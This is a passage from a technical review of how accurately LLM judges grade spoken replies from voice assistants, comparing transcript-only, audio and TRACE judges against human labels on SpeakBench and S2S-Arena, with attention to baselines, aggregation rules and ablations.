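The written instructions for raters were looser than the five-step procedure. Raters were to choose "both bad" only when the replies were "equally bad", which a rater could read as allowing the less bad reply to win. They were also to name a winner only when the difference was clear and obvious. Two careful raters could therefore disagree about when a poor reply should win.

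### The new labels and their reliability

The table gives the number of pairs with each label. The last column shows how often a second, independent rating of a random subset gave the same label.

| Dataset and aspect | Both bad | Winner | Both good | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, content | 86 | 293 | 118 | 76.0% |
| SpeakBench, voice quality | 71 | 282 | 144 | 60.0% |
| SpeakBench, paralinguistics | 383 | 99 | 15 | 82.0% |
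| SpeakBench, overall | 85 | 366 | 46 | 60.0% |
| S2S-Arena, content | 80 | 161 | 73 | 73.3% |
| S2S-Arena, voice quality | 14 | 138 | 162 | 48.3% |
| S2S-Arena, paralinguistics | 173 | 91 | 50 | 75.0% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 181 | 113 | 20 | 75.0% |

On SpeakBench, both replies failed on paralinguistics in 77% of the pairs, but only 17% of pairs were labelled "both bad" overall. In at least 298 pairs, the rater found both deliveries unacceptable but still gave an overall label better than "both bad". Paralinguistics produced a winner in only 99 pairs, compared with 293 for content. Most of these systems could not whisper, whistle or change pace on request, so raters seldom had reason to prefer one reply for its delivery. This is the best evidence that content drove preferences on SpeakBench, and it means that a transcript judge can still benefit from being scored against overall labels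 after the change of protocol.

In S2S-Arena, by contrast, 181 pairs were "both bad" overall, close to the 173 that were "both bad" on paralinguistics. Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference from SpeakBench to the purposes of the datasets, because a reply that ignores the user's emotion has failed at the main task in much of S2S-Arena. But one student labelled all of SpeakBench and another labelled all of S2S-Arena. The second student may have been less forgiving of poor delivery, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

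Chandra and colleagues also collected an overall rating before the raters labelled the separate aspects. It matched the later overall label on 74.9% of SpeakBench pairs and 87.6% of S2S-Arena pairs, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.80. These figures seem to compare each student's first rating with the same student's later one. If so, they measure how consistent each student was, but not whether the student's preferences were typical.

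The second ratings are a better check, but Chandra and colleagues do not report the subset sizes. The percentages are consistent with 50 pairs from SpeakBench and 60 from S2S-Arena. With 50 pairs, 60% agreement has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Chance also inflates the 82% agreement on SpeakBench paralinguistics, because one label is so common. If both raters used each label as often as the table shows, 82% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. For voice quality on S2S-Arena, labelling every pair "both good" would match 51.6% of the first rater's labels, while the second rating matched only 48.3%.

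The new HCoT labels rarely reversed the old ones. When both sets of labels had a winner, it was the same reply in 94.2% of SpeakBench pairs and 92.9% of S2S-Arena pairs. About nine in ten of the disagreements on SpeakBench were over whether there was a winner. The HCoT labels are therefore most useful for showing where both replies failed and on which aspect, though a few more raters per pair would make them much more trustworthy.

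### What a claim of human agreement needs

A judge's agreement with humans means little unless we know what the humans had to decide. If they gave one overall preference, high agreement may show only that the judge can recognize a better answer. An easy check is to run a transcript judge on the same labels. That judge works without sound, so only a clear improvement on its accuracy suggests that the audio helped.

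The 2026 revision of S2S-Arena shows why this baseline is needed. Jiang and colleagues compared an audio judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human preferences in 432 forced-choice comparisons. The judge agreed with the human preferences 82.9% of the time (kappa 0.66), so the researchers used it to decide 1,001 further comparisons between ten systems. The transcript judge's 78.8% is not directly comparable, because it came from a smaller Gemini model and only English pairs, but most of the audio judge's agreement could still have come from the words.

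A judge that perceives speech poorly can agree with humans even more easily when ranking whole systems. Rankings combine many comparisons, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out, and a system that gives better answers can rank higher even if the judge ignores its voice. Manakul and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.91 between an audio judge's ranking of the SpeakBench systems and the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the human one. In a separate test, the same model correctly identified which of two recordings contained faster speech 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

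## How accurate are transcript judges when delivery is scored separately?

The transcript judge matched the new labels much more often on content than on delivery. Chandra and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash on both datasets and repeated the SpeakBench test with GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracies.

| Dataset and aspect | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, content | 60.4% | 58.8% | about 30% |
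| SpeakBench, voice quality | 39.8% | 32.1% | about 29% |
| SpeakBench, paralinguistics | 29.8% | 29.8% | 77.1% |
| SpeakBench, overall | 62.7% | 60.6% | about 37% |
| S2S-Arena, content | 57.0% | – | about 26% |
| S2S-Arena, voice quality | 55.1% | – | 51.6% |
| S2S-Arena, paralinguistics | 35.4% | – | 55.1% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 45.9% | – | 57.6% |

The last column gives the constant-answer baseline, calculated from the counts of human labels. The approximate figures assume that the first and second replies won equally often, because the published counts combine their wins.

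All of the judge's scores are above the 25% chance level, and for content the judge was right about twice as often as any single fixed answer would have been. For paralinguistics, always answering "both bad" would easily have beaten the judge on both datasets. It would also have beaten the judge's overall verdicts on S2S-Arena, where the judge's 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 51%.

### Why 25% is the wrong comparison

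Suppose a guesser ignores the replies and picks each label *k* with probability *q*ₖ, while human raters use that label for a share *p*ₖ of the pairs. The guesser's expected accuracy is

Σ *q*ₖ *p*ₖ.

If all four *q*ₖ are equal, this comes to 25% whatever the human labels are. But nothing forces a guesser to use the labels equally. On SpeakBench paralinguistics, a blind guesser could score anything from 3%, by always choosing "both good", to 77%. One that said "both bad" on a random 30% of pairs and tossed a coin for the winner on the rest would be right about

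0.30 × 0.77 + 0.70 × 0.10 ≈ 30%

of the time. That is what both Gemini and GPT-4o scored, so their accuracy on its own is no evidence that they picked up anything about delivery.

Cohen's kappa would correct for this and be about 0 for the guesser just described. If the judge had used all four labels equally often, its 29.8% would correspond to a kappa of 0.06. Its actual kappa depends on how often it used each label, and Chandra and colleagues show those frequencies only for the overall verdicts.

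Another option is to calculate recall for each label, meaning the share of pairs with that human label on which the judge agreed, and then average the four figures with equal weight. The "both bad" program would get 100% on one label and 0% on the other three, for an average of 25%, which is a fair baseline for this score. On SpeakBench, however, a quarter of the score would depend on the only 15 pairs that were labeled "both good" on paralinguistics.

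The published figures do set an upper limit on recall for "both bad", the label for pairs in which the human rater considered both deliveries unacceptable. An accuracy of 29.8% means the judge labeled about 148 pairs correctly. Even if all of them were "both bad" pairs, the judge found at most 148 of the 383, so it missed at least 61% of the most common failure in the dataset.

### What the judge does without evidence

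The prompt allowed the transcript judge a "best guess" and included an instruction to name a winner only when the difference was clear and obvious. A judge without the audio could reasonably follow that instruction by always choosing a tie for delivery. But the only ties available were "both good" and "both bad", so choosing a tie meant judging whether the two voices were acceptable without hearing them.

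On S2S-Arena, the human rater labelled 181 pairs "both bad" overall, but the judge's combined verdict named a winner in 73.5% of them, or about 133 pairs. The combined verdict on this dataset is "both bad" whenever the judge labels either content or paralinguistics "both bad". For each of these pairs, the judge must therefore have decided from the words that at least one reply was delivered acceptably.

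The judge agreed with the rater on 84.1% of the 113 pairs where the rater preferred one reply. So it was good at telling which reply was better but poor at telling whether either was good enough. A developer might be able to use it to choose between two assistants, but not to decide whether an assistant is ready for customers.

The permission to guess probably wasn't the main cause. The audio judge received the recordings and a prompt without that permission, and it still named a winner in 70.7% of the same pairs. Both judges seem biased against failing both replies in a pair.

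The overall accuracies also depend heavily on the rule that combines the labels. With a simple majority vote over the three aspects, the transcript judge scored 34.4% on S2S-Arena, compared with 45.9% under the stricter rule the researchers used. They chose that rule because so many pairs in the dataset had failed on paralinguistics, so part of the gain reflects their knowledge of the labels rather than the judge's ability.

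On SpeakBench, the reply that the judge prefers on content wins overall, and delivery matters only when content is tied. A transcript judge with 29.8% accuracy on paralinguistics could therefore reach 62.7% overall. That is slightly above the 60.0% agreement between two human ratings, so a reader who saw only the overall figure could easily conclude that the judge was as good as a person.

### A description of a voice in place of the voice

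A transcript judge can mistake words about delivery for the delivery itself, as in the request for the alphabet in a film-trailer voice. The judge preferred the robotic reply, which came from a cascade of GPT-4o and a speech program. That reply's transcript includes the words "a hum in a deep dramatic voice", which closely match the user's request for a deep, authoritative voice. The other reply's transcript doesn't indicate that the assistant actually produced such a voice.

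The phrase should have counted against the robotic reply, since a system that can produce the voice doesn't need to describe it. GPT-4o had probably written a stage direction that the speech program could not perform and so read aloud. A careful reader of the transcript might have suspected this, but the judge would have had to treat the phrase as evidence of failed delivery rather than as a description of how the reply sounded.

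The instructions in this test did not include the earlier warning against rewarding a reply for describing a tone without producing it. Adding that warning might stop a transcript judge from rewarding stage directions, but the judge would still have no information about how the other voice sounded.

### Ways of being right without the sound

A transcript judge can still match some human labels for delivery. The words may contain clues about the delivery, good content may tend to come with good delivery, or the judge may default to the label people give most often.

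Speech recognition errors, like stage directions and refusals, can be written evidence of delivery, since a garbled transcript may come from a garbled voice. But they can also mislead the judge. In *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared Whisper transcripts of replies from two assistants, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Whisper made substantial errors on Kimi-Audio's replies because of their speed and prosody, which biased GPT-4o towards Qwen2.5-Omni, although human listeners had no trouble understanding the replies. GPT-4o's accuracy on this set was only 53.8%.

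Nobody seems to have counted how many SpeakBench transcripts contain useful clues about delivery. But if such clues were common and reliable, the judge should have done much better than 30% on paralinguistics.

The link between content and delivery can be tested with the label counts. Imagine a judge that knows the human content label for every SpeakBench pair and simply copies it as the label for paralinguistics. There are 86 "both bad" labels for content, compared with 383 for paralinguistics, so copying can get at most 86 of those right. It can also get at most 99 winners and 15 "both good" pairs right, giving a maximum of

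(86 + 99 + 15) / 497 ≈ 40%.

Even with perfect knowledge of the content and the most favorable overlap possible, this judge would score far below always giving the same answer. On S2S-Arena, the same calculation gives a maximum of 70%, so the counts allow a stronger link there, but the actual judge scored 35.4%.

The link looks more real for voice quality on SpeakBench, where Gemini scored 39.8%, about 11 points above what always giving the single best answer would score. That gap is too large to be sampling error. Assistants that write better replies may also tend to have better voices, or the wording may reveal which kind of system is speaking. But the effect is not robust, because GPT-4o scored 32.1%, only about 3 points above the same baseline.

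The judge's best delivery score, 55.1% for voice quality on S2S-Arena, is probably due mostly to how many pairs there were labeled "both good". The judge was right on only about 11 more pairs than a program that always answered "both good", a difference well within the margin of error. A transcript can read fluently even when the voice sounds robotic, so "both good" is a natural guess. The same model scored 15 points lower on SpeakBench, probably because only 29% of pairs there had that label.

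### Other comparisons with human ratings

Few other studies score a plain transcript judge against people who rated spoken delivery. Ge and colleagues came close, testing Whisper with GPT-4o on 728 content comparisons with human-checked labels. With three possible labels, its accuracy averaged 61.3% across helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. That is close to the content scores in the table, although the different label sets prevent a strict comparison. For another 410 comparisons of emotion, gender and character voices, they marked the transcript judges "not applicable" instead of scoring them.

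Du and colleagues tested text judges on delivery, but gave them transcripts with added notes such as "[laughs]". In their benchmark, MTalk-Bench, people listened to multi-turn conversations between users and assistants, while text models read the annotated transcripts. The researchers measured the correlation between each judge's ranking of the assistants and the human ranking. On paralinguistics, the eleven text judges' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 when they compared replies in pairs, and from 0.83 to 0.93 when they scored each reply on a checklist of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria.

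Du and colleagues conclude that text judges become reliable on non-verbal cues once someone has written the cues down, but the second range may overstate this reliability because a ranking for delivery can be close to a ranking for content. In the scores they publish for ten assistants and a set of human replies, the human rankings for content and paralinguistics have a correlation of about 0.75 on the checklists and 0.91 in pairwise comparisons. A judge that reproduced the human ranking for content and ignored delivery would therefore have come fairly close to the text judges on the checklists and beaten all of them in pairwise comparisons. Some checklist criteria also concern grammar and relevance, which text judges can assess from the words alone.

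High agreement means even less when the raters work from the judge's own evidence. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, found that an LLM judge and human annotators agreed on 82.6% of pass-or-fail decisions, slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators had seen the judge's written evidence for each decision, so they would have had trouble noticing if it left out a sarcastic tone.

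Text judges have done better at judging whether a reply suits the user, provided they are told how the user sounded. *SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,303 recorded utterances that vary in emotion, accent, age or background sound. In one example, a speaker says "Kids are talking by the door" angrily, and the assistant should respond to the annoyance. The assistants reply in writing, so their replies have no vocal delivery to assess. The judge reads the user's words, a label such as "angry" and the reply, then scores the reply from 1 to 10.

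The researchers compared these scores with human ratings for 200 of the utterances, each with replies from three systems and at least three raters per reply. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.73 on emotion, 0.66 on accent, 0.58 on background sound and 0.47 on age. The older BLEU measure, which counts phrases shared with reference answers, had a correlation of only 0.21 on emotion. The three systems differed a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a judge can raise it by recognizing which system is generally better.

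The emotion label is essential in this design because Ao and colleagues removed utterances whose wording had the same positive or negative sentiment as the voice, leaving words that are a poor guide to the speaker's feelings. People gave an average of 5.05 out of 10 to replies from a system that had only the transcript, and 7.29 to replies from one that also had the correct emotion label. The test did not include a judge without the label, but such a judge would have lacked the same information as the transcript-only system and might well have approved of its mistakes.

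### Would a "cannot tell" option help?

One remedy is to let the judge answer "cannot tell". It would then at least not have to choose between two claims about a voice when it has only the transcript. There seems to be no published test of a transcript judge grading spoken replies with this option, so it is unknown how often a judge would use it.

The nearest evidence is discouraging, and it comes from judges that did receive the audio. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) asked audio judges which of two recordings better matched an instruction, such as to whisper or sound confused. The judges could answer "tie", which was correct for half of the speaking-style pairs because both recordings matched or neither did. People chose "tie" on 85.3% of the tied pairs they rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 18.0% and GPT-4o Audio on 3.8%. On tied pairs that tested whether the speaker had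 stressed a particular word, the figures were 76.0% for people, 19.3% for Gemini and 15.3% for GPT-4o Audio.

A tie is a judgment that two recordings are equally good, although Jeon and colleagues describe choosing one as abstaining. "Cannot tell" means that the judge lacks the evidence to decide. A text model might be better at recognizing that it has no recording than an audio model is at recognizing that two recordings are equally good. Still, the models strongly tended to name a winner, which suggests that merely adding a "cannot tell" label may change little.

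Asking the judge to abstain when its confidence is low would not work well either. On SpeakBench, a judge that had learned how rarely these assistants can whisper or whistle could assign 77% probability to "both bad" before reading anything. It would have no reason to abstain, yet a developer would learn nothing about the particular pair from its answer. With the film-trailer transcript, the judge might be confident because of a phrase that misrepresents the voice. In both cases, the decision to abstain needs to depend on whether the judge has evidence of how the reply sounded, rather than on how likely its answer is to be right.

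Developers can also avoid asking a transcript judge about delivery, as Ge and colleagues did when they marked those scores "not applicable". This prevents unfounded verdicts but leaves delivery unmeasured. A "cannot tell" option would be more useful when only some transcripts justify a verdict on delivery, such as those that show a refusal to sing. A counterfactual audit could test this option. When the words reveal nothing about the voice, "cannot tell" is the only correct answer about delivery, so developers can count every other answer as a guess.

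## Can a text model judge delivery from a written description of the sound?

A developer who wants a text model to grade delivery can measure the recording first and put the measurements in the prompt. TRACE, short for Textual Reasoning over Audio Cues for Evaluation, works this way. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared TRACE with a transcript judge and an audio judge on the relabelled SpeakBench and S2S-Arena pairs in *Dimension-First Evaluation of Speech-to-Speech Models with Structured Acoustic Cues*, the January preprint of *Hearing Between the Lines*. On both datasets, TRACE's overall verdicts matched the human labels more often than either judge's did. But on S2S-Arena, most of its advantage depends on a single emotion classifier and on the rule that combines the labels.

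### From two recordings to three labels

TRACE uses existing programs and models without any further training. It grades a pair of replies in four steps:

1. Several programs transcribe, classify and measure each reply.
2. A script collects the results in a structured text record, one for each reply.
3. A language model receives the text of the user's request, the two records and the same grading instructions as the other judges. It labels content, voice quality and paralinguistics separately and explains its reasoning.
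4. A fixed rule combines the three labels into an overall verdict, which the model itself never gives.

The table shows a shortened version of one published record, which covers a SpeakBench reply in which the voice reads "Madam, in Eden, I'm Adam" aloud and then reads its words in reverse order.

| Part of the record | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Whisper | "Okay, I will do that for you. The sentence is..." |
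| Emotion | emotion2vec, a speech emotion classifier | neutral 1.0, eight other categories 0.0 |
| Accent | A classifier of English accents | US 0.69, Canada 0.43, England 0.26, and 13 others |
| Audio quality, from 1 to 5 | DNSMOS and a related model, which predict listeners' ratings | signal 4.48, background 4.70, overall 4.31 and 4.20 |
| Pitch | Signal processing | mean 139 Hz, standard deviation 25 Hz, and 20 values over time |
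| Loudness | Signal processing | mean −18.8 LUFS (a standard loudness unit), standard deviation 4.2, and 20 values over time |
| Speed | Signal processing | 170 words per minute, or 206 without pauses |

This is far more than a transcript holds, but it still leaves out a lot. A judge could hardly work out from it which word the speaker stressed. The reply has 26 words, so at 170 words per minute it lasts about nine seconds. The twenty pitch values are therefore roughly half a second apart, long enough for two or three syllables, and nothing in the record links a value to a word.

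The record gives speed only as an average over the whole reply, so a countdown that starts slowly and speeds up, one of the SpeakBench requests, could get the same figure as one at a constant pace. The record also has no entry for sarcasm, laughter, sighs or whistling.

The quality scores come from DNSMOS, which was built to evaluate programs that remove background noise. The prompt describes its overall score more broadly, as a measure of "overall naturalness and audio quality", but a synthetic voice can be free of noise and still sound flat.

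### Two rules for the overall verdict

Chandra and colleagues wrote a different rule for each dataset, based on what they thought it tested. On SpeakBench, if the model prefers one reply on content, that reply wins. If content is a tie, the reply it prefers on paralinguistics wins. If there is no winner there, the reply it prefers on voice quality wins. If there is still no winner, the content label stands.

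The S2S-Arena rule treats each label as a pair of numbers that mark whether each reply passed:

- first reply wins = (1, 0)
- second reply wins = (0, 1)
- both good = (1, 1)
- both bad = (0, 0)

The rule compares the labels for content and paralinguistics and keeps the smaller number in each position, so a reply passes overall only if it passes on both. Voice quality counts only when both labels are "both good", and it can then pick a winner.

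The S2S-Arena pair described earlier shows how much the choice of rule matters. A user says "Dogs are sitting by the door" in a disgusted voice. GPT-4o replies, in a neutral or happy voice, that the dogs seem ready for a walk, and a cascade says much the same in a neutral voice. TRACE preferred GPT-4o's reply on content and voice quality, and labelled the pair "both bad" on paralinguistics. The human rater labelled the pair "both bad" overall.

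- Under the SpeakBench rule, content has a winner, so the first reply wins.
- Under the S2S-Arena rule, content gives (1, 0) and paralinguistics gives (0, 0). The smaller numbers are (0, 0), so the verdict is "both bad".

The rater's own labels for the three aspects would also give "both bad" under the S2S-Arena rule and a win for the first reply under the SpeakBench rule. A judge could therefore agree with the rater on every aspect and still get the overall verdict wrong if a developer chose the wrong rule.

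The S2S-Arena rule may also reject two decent replies that have different strengths. If the judge prefers the first reply on content and the second on paralinguistics, the scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule takes the smaller number in each position, which gives (0, 0), or "both bad", even though a reply can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. The problem is small on S2S-Arena, where the rater labelled most pairs "both bad" anyway, but it could be large on a dataset of good replies.

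### TRACE against the other two judges

All three judges in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures are percentage agreement with the human labels, and the last column gives the constant-answer baseline.

| Dataset and aspect | Transcript judge | Audio judge | TRACE | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, content | 60.4 | 62.5 | 63.2 | about 30 |
| SpeakBench, voice quality | 39.8 | 45.6 | 50.4 | about 29 |
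| SpeakBench, paralinguistics | 29.8 | 21.4 | 39.6 | 77.1 |
| SpeakBench, overall | 62.7 | 61.1 | 68.6 | about 37 |
| S2S-Arena, content | 57.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | about 26 |
| S2S-Arena, voice quality | 55.1 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| S2S-Arena, paralinguistics | 35.4 | 37.7 | 48.1 | 55.1 |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 45.9 | 47.5 | 57.0 | 57.6 |

The judges performed similarly on content, as one would expect, because the measurements add no content beyond the words. On paralinguistics, TRACE beat the next-best judge by 10 points or slightly less on both datasets. On voice quality, it came first on SpeakBench but last on S2S-Arena.

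The 95% confidence intervals for the overall scores were:

- On SpeakBench, 64.3% to 72.7% for TRACE, 58.2% to 67.0% for the transcript judge and 56.7% to 65.4% for the audio judge.
- On S2S-Arena, 51.6% to 62.4% for TRACE, 40.4% to 51.3% for the transcript judge and 42.4% to 52.7% for the audio judge.

Some of these intervals overlap, but all the judges graded the same pairs, which allows a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether one judge was right more often than chance would explain. Chandra and colleagues found that TRACE did significantly better in all four comparisons, with p-values of 0.02 or lower.

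TRACE looks much weaker when compared with a program that always answers "both bad". On S2S-Arena, TRACE was correct on 179 of the 314 pairs overall, while the program would be correct on 181. The program would also beat TRACE on paralinguistics on both datasets. On SpeakBench, the rater found both deliveries unacceptable in 383 pairs. TRACE missed at least 186 of these, even assuming that all its correct answers were for such pairs.

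TRACE does better when measured by average recall, which gives equal weight to S2S-Arena pairs with a winner, pairs labelled "both bad" and pairs labelled "both good". Always giving the same answer scores 33% on this measure, while the published figures imply at least 47% for TRACE.

### Which measurements help

Chandra and colleagues reran TRACE, leaving out one part of the record each time. They warn that scores can vary by about 3 points because Gemini does not always give the same answer twice, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

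| Record | SpeakBench voice quality | SpeakBench paralinguistics | SpeakBench overall | S2S-Arena voice quality | S2S-Arena paralinguistics | S2S-Arena overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 50.4 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Without emotion | 50.5 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Without accent | 51.9 | 38.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 58.6 |
| Without audio quality | 40.2 | 42.4 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 60.2 |
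| Without pitch, loudness and speed | 48.9 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 52.5 | 49.7 | 59.9 |

On S2S-Arena, the emotion scores account for the entire gain. Without them, TRACE's overall accuracy fell to 42.4%, slightly below the transcript judge's, although the model still had the accent, quality, pitch, loudness and speed data. Removing any other part of the record raised overall accuracy slightly. A record with only the words and the emotion scores might do as well as the full one, but Chandra and colleagues did not test that combination.

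The same emotion scores seem to have lowered paralinguistic accuracy on SpeakBench. It rose from 39.6% to 46.2% without them, which is more than the usual variation between runs. Most SpeakBench requests are about something other than emotion, such as pace, accent or an unusual sound. An assistant might sound happy while failing to whistle, and a high score for "happy" could lead the judge to give it credit that the human rater did not. This explanation is only a guess. Overall accuracy barely moved, because the SpeakBench rule uses delivery only when content is tied.

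Removing the pitch, loudness and speed data changed paralinguistic accuracy by surprisingly little, less than a point, even though these should be the most relevant measurements in the record. About a third of the SpeakBench instructions ask for a particular pace, pitch or volume. Part of the reason may be that the record gives speed only as a single average. The model may also have been unable to tell whether a number such as 139 hertz met a request for a deep voice.

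Measurement helped most clearly with voice quality. Without the quality scores, TRACE's accuracy on SpeakBench fell by 10 points, to about the level of the transcript judge. In a separate test, Chandra and colleagues changed every SpeakBench content label to "both good" and recorded which aspect then decided the verdict. Voice quality decided about 23% of pairs for TRACE, compared with 3% to 5% for the other judges.

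The quality scores did not help nearly as much on S2S-Arena, where TRACE only equalled the constant answer on voice quality.

### How much of the gain comes from the rule

Chandra and colleagues also combined each judge's three labels by majority vote to separate the effect of the record from the effect of the rule. The table shows overall accuracy on S2S-Arena.

| Judge | Majority vote | S2S-Arena rule |
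|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Audio judge | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| TRACE | 40.4% | 57.0% |

Under majority voting, TRACE's lead over the transcript judge shrinks from 11 points to 6. The worst and best figures in the table are nearly 23 points apart. The record alone accounts for 6 of those points and the rule alone for 11.5. The remaining 5 appear only when TRACE uses both, which makes sense because the rule gives the paralinguistic label a veto, and a veto is more useful when the label is more accurate.

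The rule matters far less on SpeakBench. TRACE scored 66.5% with a majority vote and 68.6% with the SpeakBench rule, and the other two judges gained 1 to 3 points.

The S2S-Arena figure of 57.0% is therefore hard to generalize. The comparison between judges is still fair, because every judge benefited from a rule that the researchers chose when they could see the labels. But a developer with new recordings would have to choose a rule without knowing the labels, and the scores under majority voting give some idea of how much a poor choice could lower the score.

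### Fewer invented winners, more missed ones

TRACE's advantage on S2S-Arena came from pairs of replies that the rater had labelled "both bad". It named a winner in 48.6% of these pairs, while each of the other judges did so in more than 70%.

TRACE did worse when one reply was better than the other, picking the right one in 73.5% of those 113 pairs, against 84.1% for the transcript judge and 86.7% for the audio judge. A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants is better would therefore get more accurate answers from either of the other judges, at least on data like this.

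One explanation would be that the record just made the judge harsher. Suppose TRACE had started from the transcript judge's verdicts and changed winners to "both bad" at random until the share of invented winners fell from 73.5% to 48.6%. It would have withdrawn the same proportion of correct winners, leaving an accuracy on real winners of

84.1% × (48.6 / 73.5) ≈ 56%.

The actual figure was 73.5%, so TRACE was well above chance at choosing which winners to withdraw. It may have detected poor delivery from the emotion scores. It may also have identified from the text which requests called for emotion, then failed any pair in which both replies were neutral. The published results can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters most for requests that depend on the user's own voice.

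### The missing record of the user

TRACE's records describe the sound of the assistants' replies, but the model gets the user's request only as text, with no emotion scores or pitch measurements. Under the grading instructions, it must still check whether a reply shows that the assistant correctly perceived the emotion in the user's voice. On a later poster, Chandra and colleagues likewise define paralinguistics as both acknowledging and using the appropriate tone, but the records contain evidence only for judging the tone the assistant used.

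This gap affects a large part of S2S-Arena. In its 2026 version, 62% of the 293 hand-prepared prompts are in the two levels that require the assistant to notice how the user sounds. TRACE's test used a smaller, earlier release. For some of the emotional prompts, Jiang and colleagues drew on the Ryerson Emotional Speech Dataset, in which actors speak the same sentences in several emotions. The remark about the dogs is one of those sentences, so its wording doesn't indicate how the speaker feels.

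The judge may also have learned the user's tone from emotion tags in the text of the requests. FreedomIntelligence's *S2S-Arena Dataset* stores the text of a request with an emotion tag, as in "[emotion: happy]Kids are talking by the door". Chandra and colleagues put the text of each request into the judge's prompt, but do not say whether they removed such tags.

If the tags stayed in, TRACE could detect a mismatch by comparing the user's labelled emotion with the emotion scores for each reply. That would be a sensible method, but the test would have given TRACE a correct label that real users don't supply. The transcript judge would have received the same tag.

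If the tags were removed, TRACE could not have known that the speaker was disgusted by the dogs. Its "both bad" label for that pair would then be a lucky guess, perhaps prompted by two neutral voices and an instruction to look for emotion. The transcript judge labelled both deliveries good, which weakly suggests that there was no tag, because a cheerful suggestion about a walk is an obvious mismatch for a speaker marked as disgusted.

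A counterfactual audit could settle the matter, because without tags TRACE would receive identical input for a happy and a disgusted recording of the same sentence. The problem would also be easy to fix in principle, by running TRACE's emotion classifier on the user's recording as well as on the replies. Yang and colleagues already extract labels from both the user's speech and the reply in ParaS2S. The classifier would sometimes misjudge the user's emotion, and those errors would carry over into the verdict.

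### What the extra measurements cost

Chandra and colleagues calculated the cost of grading SpeakBench with GPT-4o instead of Gemini. The table shows this cost next to GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Judge | Cost | Voice quality | Paralinguistics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | $2.76 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 60.6% |
| TRACE | $4.16 | 50.0% | 36.2% | 62.1% |
| Audio judge | $12.53 | 39.1% | 17.2% | 53.4% |

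OpenAI's charge for audio input made up $10.95 of the audio judge's $12.53 cost. TRACE avoids that charge, but it needs about an hour on a rented graphics processor, which costs 42 cents, and its records make its prompts longer than a transcript judge's. The audio judge cost three times as much as TRACE, but that ratio depends on what the provider charges for audio and may not hold for other models.

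With GPT-4o, TRACE cost $1.40 (about 50%) more than the transcript judge and scored only 1.5 points higher overall. That is a difference of seven or eight pairs out of 497, which is too small to rely on. It scored 18 points higher on voice quality, however, so the extra cost seems worthwhile if the developer wants to know about the voice, but much less so if an overall preference is enough.

### The case for the method and its limits

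Chandra and colleagues argue that language models already reason well about text and can apply that ability to speech if given a cheap written description of the sound. They say audio judges are expensive and opaque, and often miss paralinguistic cues even with the recording. Judges trained on human preferences may agree better with people, but might not work as well on new kinds of material.

A written record makes it easier to check a verdict that looks wrong. A developer can see that the classifier gave "neutral" a score of 1.0, then play the reply to find out whether the classifier made a mistake. An audio judge has no such intermediate step to inspect. But the developer still can't see from the record how the model weighed its contents, and the written reasons that come with the labels may not be the real ones.

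Chandra and colleagues list three limits of their work. They tested TRACE only in English, and people in different cultures expect different amounts of vocal expression. They chose the measurements by hand and may have left out finer details that some cases need. Errors in the measuring programs can also carry over into the verdict. In the sample record, for example, "neutral" has a score of 1.0, which gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Chandra and colleagues suggest calibrating such scores or weighting them by confidence.

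Chandra and colleagues also propose letting the language model run the measuring programs itself, so that it collects only what a request requires. A judge grading a countdown could then measure the speed of each part and skip the emotion scores, which seem to have misled TRACE on SpeakBench. This would add a new source of error, because the judge could choose the wrong measurements. They have left the idea for future work.

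## Do language models reason reliably about described voices?

Even an accurate description of a voice only helps if the text model draws the right conclusion from it. On S2S-Arena, TRACE's gain depended on ready-made emotion scores, while the pitch, loudness and speed data added nothing measurable. Perhaps its model could not work out an emotion from measurements, or perhaps the measurements were too coarse for anyone to do so. A verdict based on a description can go wrong in three ways:

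- **Wrong label.** A classifier calls an angry voice happy, or a pitch tracker picks up background laughter.
- **Lost detail.** The labels are correct but omit what mattered, such as a voice that cracked on the last word.
- **Wrong inference.** The description is correct and detailed enough, but the language model misreads it.

A final score combines the effects of all three steps, so separating them takes an experiment that changes one step and keeps the others fixed. Most available experiments ask a model to name a speaker's emotion. That is only part of a judge's job, but a judge that misidentifies the user's emotion will often misjudge whether a reply suits the user.

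### Turning a voice into five labels

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Silent Letters*, introduced SpeechCueLLM, a method that describes a voice in words and adds the description to the prompt. It measures average volume, volume variation, average pitch, pitch variation and speaking rate, and then ranks each value against other utterances. If *F* is the share of those utterances with a lower value, the label is:

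- very low for *F* below 0.10
- low from 0.10 to 0.25
- medium from 0.25 to 0.75
- high from 0.75 to 0.90
- very high above 0.90

In one worked example, a speaker says that a friend is moving out of an amazing home. The other person asks "Really?", and the speaker answers "yeah". The language model classifies the "yeah" as excited when given only the words. The volume and volume variation of the "yeah" rank between the 10th and 25th percentiles, so both are labeled "low". Its pitch, pitch variation and speaking rate are all in the bottom tenth, so they are labeled "very low". When the prompt includes these labels, the model classifies the "yeah" as neutral.

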